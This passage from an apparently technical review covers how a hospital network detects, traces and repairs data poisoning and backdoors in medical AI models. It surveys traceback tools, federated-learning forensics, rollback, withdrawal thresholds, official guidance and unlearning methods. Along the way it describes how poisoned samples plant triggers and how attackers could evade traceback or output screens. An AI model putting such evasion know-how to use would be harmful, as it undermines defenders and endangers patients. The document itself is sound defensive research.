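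The poisoned samples that the tool missed mattered little in the one attack where the researchers checked, which used a pair of eyeglasses in photographs of faces as its trigger. Leaving out the missed photographs lowered the attack success rate by only 0.08 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of poisoned photographs at random lowered it by about 1 point. Spectral signatures did much worse on the same attack, since only 43% of the photographs they identified were poisoned.

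The researchers also tried to defeat their own tool. In one test, they made the poisoned samples affect the model more like clean ones do. This lowered the tool's precision only to 96%, but cut the attack's success rate from over 99% to 28%.

These results depend on conditions that a hospital may not meet. Someone has to notice the error and know the right answer. The owner needs the full training data, which a hospital that buys its model usually will not have. The tool assumes that no more than half the dataset is poisoned. It finds only the poison behind the error being investigated, so a separate attack on the same model would need its own trace. None of the datasets was medical, and the backdoor attacks with false labels poisoned 10% of the training data by default, a far larger share than 250 scans in a million.

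The network would also have to choose an error to start from. A clean model that misses one cancer in ten makes many errors unrelated to poisoning. Shan and colleagues suggest using the tool's first round to distinguish these from errors caused by poisoning. If the wrong answer weakens whichever cluster the model forgets, the tool can't rule out either cluster, and the owner should treat the error as ordinary or as an evasion attack. They tested this on 2,000 evasion attacks and 500 ordinary errors, and the tool never misidentified one as poisoning. A network could therefore run the tool on many missed cancers instead of guessing which one to trace.

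But those 500 errors came from models trained on standard datasets without a batch of systematically wrong labels. If one hospital had carelessly labelled hundreds of similar cancers "clear", those scans would have caused the model's errors. The tool would probably identify them, because it looks for samples that caused an error, whether or not the person who supplied them meant harm.

### Traceback when hospitals train jointly

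*Poison Forensics* needs all the training data in one place, so it can't be used for federated learning, in which the hospitals do not pool their data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024; presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025) describes a method for this case, called FLForensics, which looks for the hospital responsible instead of the individual scans.

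During training, the central server saves the model and every hospital's changes at certain rounds. After somebody finds an error, the server calculates how far each hospital's changes pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The score for hospital i is

sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾

Here x is the misread scan, y the wrong answer and wₜ the model at round t. The loss ℓ is lower when the model is more confident in the wrong answer, and its gradient ∇ℓ shows which changes to the model would raise the loss. The hospital's change is gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, and αₜ is the server's step size in that round. A positive score means the hospital made the wrong answer more likely.

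Using this score alone, the server could blame an honest hospital. A screening centre whose scans are nearly all healthy pushes the model towards answering "clear" for everyone, including the patient whose cancer the model missed. The server therefore calculates a second score, s′, using an unrelated scan labelled "clear", or even a random image. The screening centre should score highly on both. An attacker who has taught the model to call only certain cancers clear should have a high s but a low s′.

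The method groups hospitals with similar pairs of scores and keeps the groups whose average s is positive. It then calculates the ratio of s′ to s for each group and for all these groups together, and labels a group malicious if its ratio is no higher than the overall ratio. For example, if a poisoned hospital has s = 8 and s′ = 1, and the screening centre has s = 6 and s′ = 9, their ratios are 0.13 and 1.5. The overall ratio is 10/14, or 0.71, so the method labels only the poisoned hospital malicious.

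The drawback of this rule is that at least one group must always be at or below the overall ratio, because that ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios. If any group has a positive average score, the method will identify a culprit even when the error was an ordinary one. A screening centre that formed the only such group would be blamed. The server must therefore establish that poisoning caused the error before it runs the method. Jia and colleagues assume that someone has already done this, though they also describe a way to adapt their method to check.

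They report that it accurately identified malicious participants on five standard datasets, including when attackers tried to evade it. Defences applied during training had been ineffective in most of these tests. But four of the datasets contained ordinary images and the fifth contained tweets. Also, 20 of the 100 participants were malicious by default, whereas a single bad hospital among fifty would be only 2% of the participants.

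According to Abtahi and colleagues, current medical systems for federated learning do not perform this kind of analysis. FLForensics suggests that they could if the server is honest and keeps each hospital's changes to the model. That may be difficult, because privacy protections in federated learning often restrict the server's access to those changes. The hospitals would have to decide before training whether to let the server store them.

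## Discarding outputs and taking the model out of use

Tracing poisoned data to its source can take months, and patients still need scans in the meantime. The hospital network therefore has to decide what to do with a suspect model before knowing whether anyone has attacked it. The network can reject individual outputs, suspend the model for some patients, withdraw it altogether or return to an earlier version.

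To reject individual outputs, the network needs a way to recognise wrong answers without relying on the model. A radiologist could read every scan that the model labels as clear and overrule it when necessary. This would catch many errors, but it would take up most of the time that the model saves.

The network can suspend the model for some patients only if it knows whom the poison affects. If the model has begun to miss cancers in women under fifty, radiologists could read those women's mammograms unaided and keep using the model for everyone else. But the network may have noticed only part of the problem. In Joe and colleagues' experiments with intensive care records, errors meant for heavier patients at first affected lighter ones too. The network should test the model separately on the patients it is still used for, although a test on clean scans would still miss a backdoor.

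Withdrawing the model requires the least knowledge, because the network needs only a good reason to distrust it. According to NIST, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay immediately after users poisoned it. Nobody's treatment depended on Tay, but a hospital that withdraws a model needs another way to do the work.

### Going back to an earlier version

The network can keep a model in use by restoring an earlier version, but this helps only if that version was trained before the poison arrived. Suppose the network retrains its model on the whole archive every month. An attacker's scans enter the archive in March, and radiologists notice the missed cancers in October. Restoring September's version would not help, because it was trained on the same poisoned scans. The network needs February's version, which it can restore only if somebody kept a copy.

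The missed cancers can help to date the attack. The network can run each saved version of the model on the scans that October's version misread and see when the errors begin. The poison may have arrived earlier, because a small number of poisoned samples can have no effect, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If the errors begin with May's version, April's may also have learned from poisoned scans, but too few to cause errors. In that case, April's version might be safe to use, but the network could not safely retrain on April's data.

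The Health Sector Coordinating Council is a coalition of American healthcare organisations and companies that advises the government. Its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) recommends restoring a "known-good" version after an incident, with a shortened round of validation before that version returns to use. Validating it again is sensible because the patients and scanners may have changed since February. But validation cannot show that the old version is clean, since the poisoned versions passed the network's tests too. The training records could provide better evidence, for example if they showed that the suspected contributor had sent nothing before March.

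Sometimes no clean version of the model exists. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) warns that bad data can compromise both the model trained on it and any later model built on that model. If a vendor built its product on a poisoned model, every version it has sold could have the fault.

### Screening a language model's answers

Alber and colleagues, who simulated the vaccine misinformation attack, also developed an automatic screen for rejecting individual outputs. It compares a language model's medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between diseases, treatments and drugs. If the model writes that a drug treats a disease and the graph does not support that relation, the screen flags the statement. The owner can use the screen without access to the training data and without knowing what the attacker did.

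According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the screen caught 91.9% of harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7%. The F1 score combines the share of harmful content that a screen catches with the share of its flags that are correct, so the two figures imply that about four in five flags were correct.

These are good results, but an owner who relied on the screen would still be using a poisoned model. If 7% of the model's answers were harmful and the screen caught 91.9% of those, about one answer in 175 would be harmful and unflagged.

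False alarms could be a bigger nuisance in use than in the test. The false alarm rate can't be calculated from the two figures alone, because it also depends on what share of the test answers were harmful. If half were harmful, the screen wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, in a clinic where one answer in 100 was harmful, it would flag about 23 answers in every 100, only one of them harmful. The false alarm rate would be lower if fewer than half of the test answers were harmful.

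The screen also cannot catch some errors because of how it works. It checks only what the model writes, so it cannot detect that a warning to seek urgent care for chest pain is missing. It compares statements with a graph of general medical knowledge, so it would accept a standard treatment for a patient who is allergic to it. If a discharge summary invented a normal blood test, the graph would contain nothing about that patient to contradict it. If the graph is out of date, the screen might flag a new treatment and accept an abandoned one.

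An attacker who knew about the screen could exploit these gaps. The screen also cannot check the network's cancer model, because a database of general facts does not show whether a particular scan is clear.

### When to suspend the model

Suppose a clean model brings a benefit b per case, compared with working without it, and a poisoned model does harm H. If p is the probability that the model is poisoned, the average value of using it for one more case is

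(1 − p) × b − p × H

The network should suspend the model when this is negative, which happens when

p > b / (b + H)

If the benefit b is 1 and the harm H is 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The network should then suspend a model whose chance of being poisoned is above 5%, even if the model is probably clean. Waiting for proof of poisoning makes sense only if the harm would be small compared with the benefit.

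The third-party guide from the Health Sector Coordinating Council similarly tells hospitals to suspend an AI system "if risk of harm outweighs benefit of continued operation", but it does not suggest a threshold or explain how to estimate the risk.

Estimating p is the hardest part. Suppose two models disagree on mammograms twice as often as usual in one month, which would happen by chance 0.7% of the time. Suppose also that the network had believed one model in 1,000 to be poisoned, and that poison would cause this much disagreement half the time. The probability of poisoning then rises from 0.1% to about 7%, which is enough to suspend the model. If the network had started from one in 10,000, the same evidence would raise the probability only to 0.7%. Nobody can say which starting point is closer to the truth, because there is no documented case of a poisoned medical model harming a patient.

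Careless labels could do the same harm as poisoning, so the network does not have to determine whether there was an attack. It can let p be the probability that the model is causing this harm for any reason, which is higher than the probability of poisoning and easier to estimate from past faults.

The answer also depends on which patients the network counts. Suppose the poison affects only women under fifty, who make up 5% of patients. The poisoned model does each of them 19 units of harm but still gives every other patient 1 unit of benefit. Averaged over all patients, the harm and benefit cancel out (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0). Under the rule, the network would then never withdraw the model, even if it were certain of the poisoning. For the younger women alone, the threshold for withdrawal is still a 5% probability of poisoning. The network should therefore apply the rule separately to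 each group it has reason to think is affected.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule takes the alternative to the model for granted. Suppose radiologists have relied on the model for years and now do worse without it, by an amount f per case. Compared with this weaker alternative, a clean model's benefit rises to b + f and a poisoned model's harm falls to H − f. The threshold becomes

(b + f) / (b + H)

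If f is 3, the threshold rises from 5% to 20%. A hospital whose staff have lost their skills may therefore do better to keep using a model that another hospital should suspend.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) calls this loss of skill "particularly insidious" because it makes the manual alternative worse over time. It asks hospitals to write down how staff would do the work without each clinical AI system, test the procedure at least once a year, and check that staff can carry it out.

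There may still be too few skilled radiologists. Suppose they can read 1,000 scans a week with the model and 800 without it, and 1,000 new scans arrive every week. Suspending the model adds 200 scans a week to the backlog, so after four weeks each new patient waits a week longer for a result. The rule applies to one case at a time, so it doesn't account for this growing delay. The network could limit the delay by using the model for the patients whom the suspected poison is least likely to affect.

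In its governance guide, the council asks hospitals to estimate the effect of losing a system for an hour, a day, three days and a week, and to keep enough staff and equipment to work manually for a defined period. Hospitals should probably plan for longer than a week if a model is poisoned, because finding the cause and validating a replacement could take months.

A low threshold also helps an attacker who wants the model switched off, since a believable hoax alone might raise p above 5%. The network can reduce this risk by making sure it can manage without the model for a while.

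### Reconsidering past results

Suspending the model prevents new errors but doesn't help patients whose cancers it has already missed. To find those patients, the network needs a record of the model version, input and output for every case.

The recorded model version shows which results came from a poisoned model, and the output shows which patients the model marked as clear. With the input, the network can run the same scan through a clean model or search it for a trigger. The network should keep the input exactly as the model received it, because the program that prepares scans for the model may change details that affect the answer. It also helps to record whether the radiologist followed the model's advice.

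Suppose the network has used its model for ten months on 6,000 scans a month, and the model marked 90% of them clear. Without a record of which version read each scan, the network would have to doubt all 54,000 clear results. If the record shows that only the last five months' versions were poisoned, 27,000 results are in doubt. The network could run those scans through February's clean version and ask radiologists to reread the ones it flags as suspicious, perhaps a few thousand. If nobody had stored the scans as the model received them, the network would first have to recover them from each hospital's archive. Even a clean model misses some cancers, so this search would not find every patient whose cancer the poisoned versions missed.

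In its governance guide, the Health Sector Coordinating Council asks hospitals to establish after an incident which patients the system may have affected, which clinical decisions relied on its outputs, and how long the exposure lasted. It also tells them to save the model's parameters, configuration and logs before attempting any repair. If the network's staff return to February's model by overwriting October's, they destroy the model that a traceback tool would need to examine.

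The network should also find out where else the outputs went. If one hospital used the model's "clear" results to label new training scans, the next model could learn the same errors even after the network removed everything the attacker sent.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance covers preventing poisoning much more than responding to it. The poisoning section of NIST's taxonomy lists ways to repair a model once its owner has found a backdoor, and mentions tracing the attack to its source. It does not cover when to stop using the model or what to do about its past results. Hospital procedures are outside the taxonomy's purpose, which is to classify attacks and defences.

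The NSA wrote its guidance with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance gives response steps for data but not for deployed models. It recommends storing training data in a digitally signed database and checking the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the owner should "abort the training and conduct a comprehensive database audit". Anyone who downloads a dataset should also compare each file's hash, or digital fingerprint, with the published one and discard files that do not match.

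Both checks catch changes made after the data has been signed or fingerprinted, so they would miss poisoned scans that a technician submits through the normal process. The guidance mentions planning for incidents once a system is in use, but gives no steps for withdrawing a deployed model or returning to an earlier version.

The guidance's advice on recognising an attack could also mislead an owner who faces stealthy poisoning. It says that gradual changes in a model's performance more likely come from drift, meaning that new data has come to differ from the training data, while abrupt, dramatic changes more likely come from an attacker. An attack that lowered a model's sensitivity by half a point a month would therefore look like drift. One remedy the guidance recommends for drift is regular retraining on the latest data, which would train the model on more of the attacker's scans.

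The Health Sector Coordinating Council's governance guide gives a better warning for this case. It says the clinical effects of data poisoning "may be delayed and subtle", and gives the example of accuracy that falls gradually for particular groups of patients.

The council also gives the fullest response steps. In the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Previews for A.I. Cybersecurity Guidance* (2025), it announced a playbook for recovering from AI incidents, as part of work on threats that include model poisoning. It also set the aims of containing compromised models quickly and keeping backups whose integrity hospitals can verify. The 2026 governance guide sets out this sequence for AI incidents in general:

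1. Remove the system from clinical work, using a kill switch or the manual procedure, and save the evidence before changing anything.
2. Isolate the affected data sources, notify the vendors and tell clinical leaders.
3. Examine the model's behaviour, the data and the access logs to find the cause, and check whether other AI systems share the affected parts.
4. Before the system returns to use, correct the cause, validate the model again and decide whether any patients need follow-up.

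The council's third-party guide adds advice for hospitals that buy their models, such as using contracts that require vendors to report an incident within 2 to 24 hours, depending on its severity. It also recommends defining in advance what would count as an all-clear and monitoring the system more closely during recovery. Both guides are voluntary, and this one does not cover models that a hospital develops itself, such as the network's cancer model.

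The governance guide's conditions for returning a model to use are both too weak and too strict for stealthy poisoning. The guide requires the model to meet its original performance benchmarks again, but a backdoored model would have met them the first time. It also requires a test on data representative of the period of the incident. This test is more useful because the data should include the kinds of patients for whom the model went wrong, though it could still miss a backdoor.

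The guide also requires the hospital to identify and correct the root cause. That may be impossible, because a planted feature can look exactly like a natural one and access logs may be missing. Taken literally, the requirement would keep some models out of use permanently. The network could meet the requirement's purpose by training a new model only on scans it has separate reasons to trust.

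## Cleansing the dataset and repairing the model

Going back to February's model is a temporary fix, because the hospital network will eventually want a model trained on newer scans. The simplest repair is to delete the poisoned scans from the archive and train a new model on the rest. If the network has found every poisoned scan, the new model has nothing harmful to learn from and the attack is over, but the network can rarely know that it has found them all.

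### Retraining with some poison left

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how well retraining works when the owner has found only part of the poison. Corrective unlearning is their term for removing the effect of manipulated data from a trained model when only part of that data is known. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (also 50,000 training images, but of 100 kinds of object) and PCam, a set of lymph-node tissue images labeled by whether cancer has spread there.

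They tested two kinds of manipulation on the everyday images. The first was a backdoor with false labels, triggered by a small white patch. The second swapped the labels of half the images in two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They manipulated 1% of the training images, except in the cat-and-dog test, where they needed 10% to see a clear effect. They then identified a random share of the manipulated images for each repair method, from 10% to 100% in steps of ten points, and averaged the results over three runs.

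Retraining did not weaken the backdoor when the researchers had found less than 80% of the poisoned images, and even finding 80% was not enough to remove it. If 500 images are poisoned, finding 80% of them leaves 100, or 0.2% of the dataset, which can teach the new model the same trigger. The researchers saw similar results when they poisoned only 0.2% of the images to begin with.

Whether a backdoor survives therefore depends on how many poisoned samples remain, rather than what share the owner has found. In Lukas and Kerschbaum's experiments on CIFAR-10, five poisoned images were enough for a backdoor that worked 69% of the time. An owner who found 99% of 500 such images would still have five left. The gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' language models failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250, so removing 150 of those 250 would probably have been enough to stop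 it. An owner facing a real attack does not know how many poisoned samples there were, so cannot calculate how many remain.

Retraining worked better against the swapped labels than against the backdoor, and the results improved steadily as the researchers found more of the swapped labels. This is probably because the dataset also held thousands of correctly labelled cats and dogs, and removing each false label gave the correct ones more weight. No clean image contained the white patch, so nothing in the remaining data contradicted the backdoor.

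These experiments may make the owner's task easier than it would be in practice. The known poison was a random sample of all the poison, as it would be if the network inspected scans at random and recognised every bad one. If a filter found the poison, the known samples would be the easiest to detect, and the rest might look quite different.

### Weakening the parameters behind a backdoor

In the same study, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) removed the backdoor when the researchers had found only 10% of the poisoned samples. SSD shrinks parameters that matter much more for the known poisoned samples than for the dataset as a whole, and it does not retrain the model.

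Let p be a parameter's importance for the known poison and d its average importance over the whole dataset. Importance here means how sensitive the model's error is to a small change in that parameter. SSD leaves the parameter alone unless p/d exceeds a chosen threshold. Otherwise it multiplies the parameter by

min(λd/p, 1)

where λ sets the strength of the repair. If λ is 1 and the parameter is 800 times as important for the poison as for the dataset, SSD reduces it to 1/800 of its value.

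Fifty poisoned images can be enough because they contain the same trigger as the other 450 and so point to the same parameters. The 450 unknown images are still in the dataset used for comparison, but they make up less than 1% of it and hardly affect the average d. SSD also does no further training, so the model cannot relearn the trigger from those images.

SSD failed completely on the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues found that a few parameters had ratios as high as 800 with the backdoor, but no ratio reached 200 with the swapped labels. A model uses much of what it has learned about cats to recognise dogs, and they infer that the confusion between the two classes was spread across many parameters, so SSD had no small set to shrink.

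Removing the backdoor with SSD also lowered the model's average accuracy on clean images, by about 9 percentage points from 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and by about 3 points from 73.8% on CIFAR-100. A cancer model that lost 9 points of accuracy might do more harm than the backdoor did.

On the medical images, the researchers tested only the backdoor. Retraining again did badly until they had found most of the poison, while SSD again worked when they had found only a small share. A method called Scrub, which had done poorly on the everyday images, also worked well. Scrub pushes the model away from the labels on the known poison. With ten labels, this does not determine which of the other nine is right, but PCam has only two, so moving away from the wrong label leads to the right one. The network's cancer model also has two labels, "suspicious" and "clear".

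In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) reduced the damage that SSD does. They thought SSD often shrank the wrong parameters because its importance estimates were unreliable. If the estimate of d is wrongly close to zero, p/d becomes huge and SSD shrinks a parameter that the model needs. They used a different estimate that produces fewer extreme values.

They also changed how the owner decides when to stop. Their method shrinks more and more parameters until the model gives the attacker's label to the known poisoned images only 20% as often as before. It stops short of zero because some of those images may really belong to the class the attacker chose, and the model would misclassify them only if the repair damaged it.

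The researchers repeated the backdoor tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images, and averaged the results over the different shares of those images that had been found. They measured how often the repaired model gave the right answer when the trigger was present, relative to a model retrained without any of the poison.

| Repair | Right answers despite the trigger | Change in accuracy on clean images |
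|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 0 |
| Retraining without the known poison | 41% | 0 |
| SSD | 83% | −5.7 points |
| *Potion* | 94% | −1.4 points |

Even with a single known poisoned image, *Potion* reached 68% on average, while SSD did no better than leaving the model unrepaired. *Potion*'s results varied widely between tests, and a hospital could not accept a repair that leaves the backdoor working on some patients. Still, the average suggests that even one confirmed sample can help a great deal in repairing a model.

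Schoepf and colleagues also tested other triggers and a different type of model, but not swapped labels. All their datasets had at least ten classes, and the 20% stopping point could be wrong for a model with only two. If an attacker had added a trigger to random scans and labelled them all "clear", most of those scans might really be clear. Forcing the model to change its answer on 80% of them would then teach it to raise false alarms. The network would first have to ask radiologists which labels were false.

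### When the owner knows all the poison

Methods like SSD are called machine unlearning. Researchers developed many of them so that a company could honor a person's request to delete their data without retraining its model. In that case, the company knows exactly which samples to remove. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di et al., 2024) tests whether unlearning can remove poison when the model's owner also knows exactly which samples are poisoned.

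The researchers tested eight methods, including SSD, and gave each one a complete list of the poisoned samples and up to 10% of the computing time used for the original training. The models were an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and GPT-2, a small language model, adapted to classify film reviews. The researchers poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the data. No method matched retraining across the attacks, and they conclude that such methods are not yet "ready for prime time".

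Some unlearning methods did well against one kind of poisoning and badly against another. Indiscriminate poisoning with 1,250 images lowered the image classifier's accuracy to 70%. Training it further on the clean images raised its accuracy to 87%, close to the 89% achieved by retraining. The same method typically failed against targeted poisoning, but the model's accuracy on ordinary images stayed high, so an owner who checked only accuracy would have thought that both repairs had worked. *MUBox* (2025), another comparison of unlearning methods, also found that results varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack when the owner had identified the poison.

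Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why the methods failed to undo the poisoning. First, poisoned samples change the model's parameters much more than the same number of ordinary samples, so undoing the change takes more time than the methods were given. Second, the change is in a direction that further training on clean data barely affects. Experiments on simpler models supported both explanations.

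These results make retraining a fairly easy choice for an owner who knows all the poison and can afford to retrain. A hospital network that trained its own scan model probably can, since it has already paid for that training once. SSD and *Potion* are more useful when some of the poison is still unknown, because retraining then fails regardless of how much computing time the owner has. The choice is harder for a company that has spent months training a language model, because it may be unable to afford retraining even when it knows all the poison and retraining would be more reliable.

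### Starting from one misread scan

An owner can use the evidence already available to look for the rest of the poison. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single input that the poisoned model gets wrong. The method also requires the model and all its training data, but no knowledge of the attack.

The method estimates how much each training image contributed to the wrong answer. Such estimates are often too inaccurate to identify poison on their own, so the researchers looked at how they changed when the misread image was given a random label, and when it was blurred, rotated or recoloured. The estimated contribution of the poisoned images fell every time, because the model had learned from them to link that image with that wrong answer. The contributions of clean images showed no consistent trend. The method flags a training image if its contribution falls sharply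 under nearly all of these changes, and the owner then retrains the model without the flagged images.

The researchers tried three attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, poisoning between 125 and 500 images. They counted a repair as successful if the attack then worked less than 5% of the time. Their method succeeded in all six tests, and the next best methods in three.

In one test against a clean-label attack aimed at one chosen image, the method found only 19.4% of the 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, but removing them stopped the attack completely. When the other 80.6% were removed instead, the attack still succeeded every time. The researchers conclude that only a few of the poisoned images made the attack work. The comparison is not quite fair, because the first repair also removed thousands of clean images and the second removed none. But the second result alone shows that an owner could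 delete four fifths of the poisoned images without stopping the attack.

How much poison the owner had to remove depended heavily on the type of attack, and it was nearly all of it when the trigger was a faint pattern across the whole image. Starting the search from a poisoned training image instead of a misread one was also unreliable. On CIFAR-10, this found only 8.4% of the clean-label poison, and the attack still worked every time.

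In the six tests, only 2% to 37% of the images that the method flagged were poisoned. These figures imply that it wrongly removed about 600 to 4,200 clean images from datasets of 50,000. Retraining worked well despite these mistakes, and so did training the existing model further on the remaining images. SSD and Scrub did not, because they treated the clean images as poison and damaged what the model had learned from them. An owner who wants to use SSD therefore needs a short and accurate list of poisoned images, which a method that starts from an error may not provide.

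Using more misread images makes the flagging more accurate. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, 49% of the flagged images were poisoned with one misread image and 67% with five, while ten brought little further gain. The misread images all shared the same trigger, so the network would have to choose missed cancers that it thought had the same cause.

### Starting from a few verified samples

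*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) requires more from the owner at the start, because someone has to verify a small set of training images, some definitely clean and some definitely poisoned. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, this set held 20 clean images, two from each of the ten classes, and two poisoned ones.

A neural network, trained on a separate dataset, turns each image into a list of numbers so that similar images have similar lists. SAGE then compares every unverified image with the 22 verified ones. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and verified image j, and gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, the estimated chance that image i is poisoned is

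Σⱼ exp(τsᵢⱼ)gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τsᵢⱼ)

The number τ controls how much more weight the most similar images receive. SAGE removes the image if the formula gives at least 0.5. Suppose τ is 13, and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to each of the two poisoned images and 0.6 to each of the twenty clean ones. The formula gives 0.83, so SAGE removes the image. If its similarity to the clean images were 0.8, the formula would give 0.27 and SAGE would keep the image.

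Han and colleagues tested three clean-label attacks without triggers, each at three strengths and with 500 poisoned images. In every case, SAGE found at least 480 of those images on average, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. These results suggest that a small number of known samples is sometimes enough to find poison that is hard to see, which Goel and colleagues had doubted.

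SAGE did less well against backdoors. It reduced the success rates of four clean-label backdoors from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. A rival method, FLARE, reduced three of those rates to 10% or less, but it removed so much clean data that the model's accuracy fell to about 50%.

One of the attacks without triggers is a clean-label attack that Li and colleagues also used on CIFAR-10, so the results can be roughly compared. The defences in this table include Deep k-NN, which removes images whose labels disagree with those of similar images, and EPIC, which removes images that stand apart from the rest during training. Han and colleagues tested both alongside SAGE. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 95% of their trials.

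| Method | What the owner must know | Poisoned images removed, of 500 | Clean images removed | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ-Influence | One misread image | 97 | about 2,800 | 0% |
| SAGE | 2 poisoned and 20 clean images | 480 | about 420 | 5% |
| Deep k-NN | No verified images | 39 | about 190 | 10% |
| EPIC | No verified images | 60 | about 20,100 | 5% |

Deep k-NN removed only 39 poisoned images, but the attack still mostly failed. Those 39 may have included the few that mattered. But every defence that Han and colleagues tried against this attack left the model about 4 to 7 points less accurate, even Deep k-NN, which removed less than 0.5% of the data. Something else about their retraining may therefore have lowered the accuracy and weakened the attack. SAGE's record of finding the poison is stronger evidence for the method than the attack's low success rate afterwards.

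Verifying the two poisoned images would be the hardest part for a hospital. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of clean-label poison. The hospital might instead confirm samples through access logs, a confession or a successful trace. It would also have to identify the clean images correctly, and the researchers did not test what happens if a poisoned image is included among them by mistake.

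They also warn that SAGE may do worse on medical images, because the network that compares the images was trained on everyday photographs. An attacker could make the poisoned samples less alike, so that two of them would be little help in finding the rest, though each might then do less damage. They have not tested this. One 2026 study found poison that filtering did not remove even when the defender knew how it had been placed.

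### Removing genuine patients

Deleting some clean data at random often does little harm. If the network deleted a random 2% of its million scans, it would lose 20,000 but could expect almost the same model. Many filters, however, flag unusual samples, so they are more likely to delete scans of patients with rare diseases.

Suppose the archive contains 1,000 scans of a rare type of tumour, and a filter that removes 2% of all scans removes 40% of these. The model then has only 600 examples of the tumour to learn from. If it therefore misses more of these tumours, the network may not notice, because the test set will contain only a few. The repair would then have caused the kind of hidden error the network was trying to remove.

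The cleansing experiments barely test this risk, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images in every class and so contain no rare classes. Average accuracy is also a poor guide, since a model trained on CIFAR-100 could lose the ability to recognise one class altogether and its accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point. Goel and colleagues mention the danger briefly, citing earlier research in which making models less sensitive to small groups in the data harmed accuracy and fairness. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that filters can even make a model worse overall.

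Including verified clean images from every class may limit the loss of clean data. When Han and colleagues chose SAGE's verified images at random instead of taking two from each class, the method wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. Some classes had no verified example, so their ordinary images may have looked suspicious. A hospital's verified scans should therefore cover rare diseases, all age groups and every type of scanner.

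The network can also check the scans the filter flags instead of deleting them. It could compare the share of scans flagged in each group of patients and look closely at any group whose share is much higher than average. A biopsy could confirm that a flagged scan shows cancer. If only the label is false, the network can correct it and keep the scan. If someone has altered the image, the network may be able to replace it with the original from the scanner's archive. Both options keep the patient in the dataset but take staff time, and 20,000 flagged scans would be too many to check by hand. The network could start with the rare diseases, where each scan matters most.

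### Repair without finding the poison

All these repairs need some knowledge of the poison. But Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an owner can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, even a provably undetectable one planted by a dishonest trainer. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

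The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty computer programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y without knowing which inputs it gets wrong, you can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results, which cancels out the u. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so if you repeat this 101 times with different values of u, the most common answer will be wrong only about 1% of the time.

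The same approach can work for a model that is accurate on most inputs but has a backdoor on a few. Suppose the length of a hospital stay rises linearly with the patient's illness severity score. If the model predicts 7 days for a score of 10 and 17 days for a score of 30, the prediction for a score of 20 should be 12 days. The owner can use that figure instead of the model's own prediction, where an attacker may have planted an error. In the researchers' method, the owner queries the model at random points that resemble ordinary cases, so the attacker cannot predict which ones to corrupt. Querying only slight variations of the patient's record would be unsafe, because a backdoor could cover all of those too.

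The owner only needs to be able to query the model, so the method could suit a hospital that has bought a model and cannot see its parameters or training data. The method does not assume that the seller is honest, but it does require the model to be accurate on average, which the hospital can test.

The stronger assumption is that the correct answers follow a simple pattern the owner knows in advance, such as a straight line, a polynomial or a rule that depends on only a few yes-or-no features. The researchers show that no method of this kind can work without an assumption about the data. A simple risk score based on blood tests might come close to meeting the stronger assumption. As far as anyone knows, no such pattern in a scan's pixels determines whether it shows cancer, so the network could not use the method for its cancer model.

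The repair guarantees only that predictions will be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. An individual patient can still receive a wrong prediction, but not because an attacker chose it. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such repairs could eventually work on real models.

### Testing whether a repair worked

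A repaired model should be correct on the inputs that the poison affected and as accurate as before on all others. Goel and colleagues measure these separately. Ordinary test accuracy only measures performance on the unaffected inputs.

If the network knows the trigger, it can add the trigger to clean scans with confirmed diagnoses and check whether the model still calls cancers clear. Even if the model gets all of 100 such scans right, the backdoor could still work about 3% of the time, since a 3% failure rate would go unseen in 100 scans about one time in twenty. If the attack had no trigger and affected women under fifty, the network needs confirmed cancers from that group. If the model detects 40 out of 50, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%, so the network could not be sure that the repair had brought sensitivity back to 80%.

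The network should not use its old training data for these tests. Schoepf and colleagues point out that a successful repair lowers the model's score on data that still contains unknown poison, because the repaired model gives those samples their true labels, which count as errors when compared with the poisoned labels. An owner could mistake the lower score for damage and undo a good repair. The known poison is a better guide, but good results on it do not prove that the repair works on the rest. The network could leave some of the poison it has found out of the repair, then check whether the repair works on those samples too. This would show how well the repair works on undiscovered poison, provided that the undiscovered samples are similar to the ones left out.

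Another common check can be misleading. It tests whether the model still makes unusually small errors on the deleted samples, which would suggest that they still influence it. Most of the unlearning methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested did well on this check, but a more sensitive one showed that none had fully removed the samples' influence.

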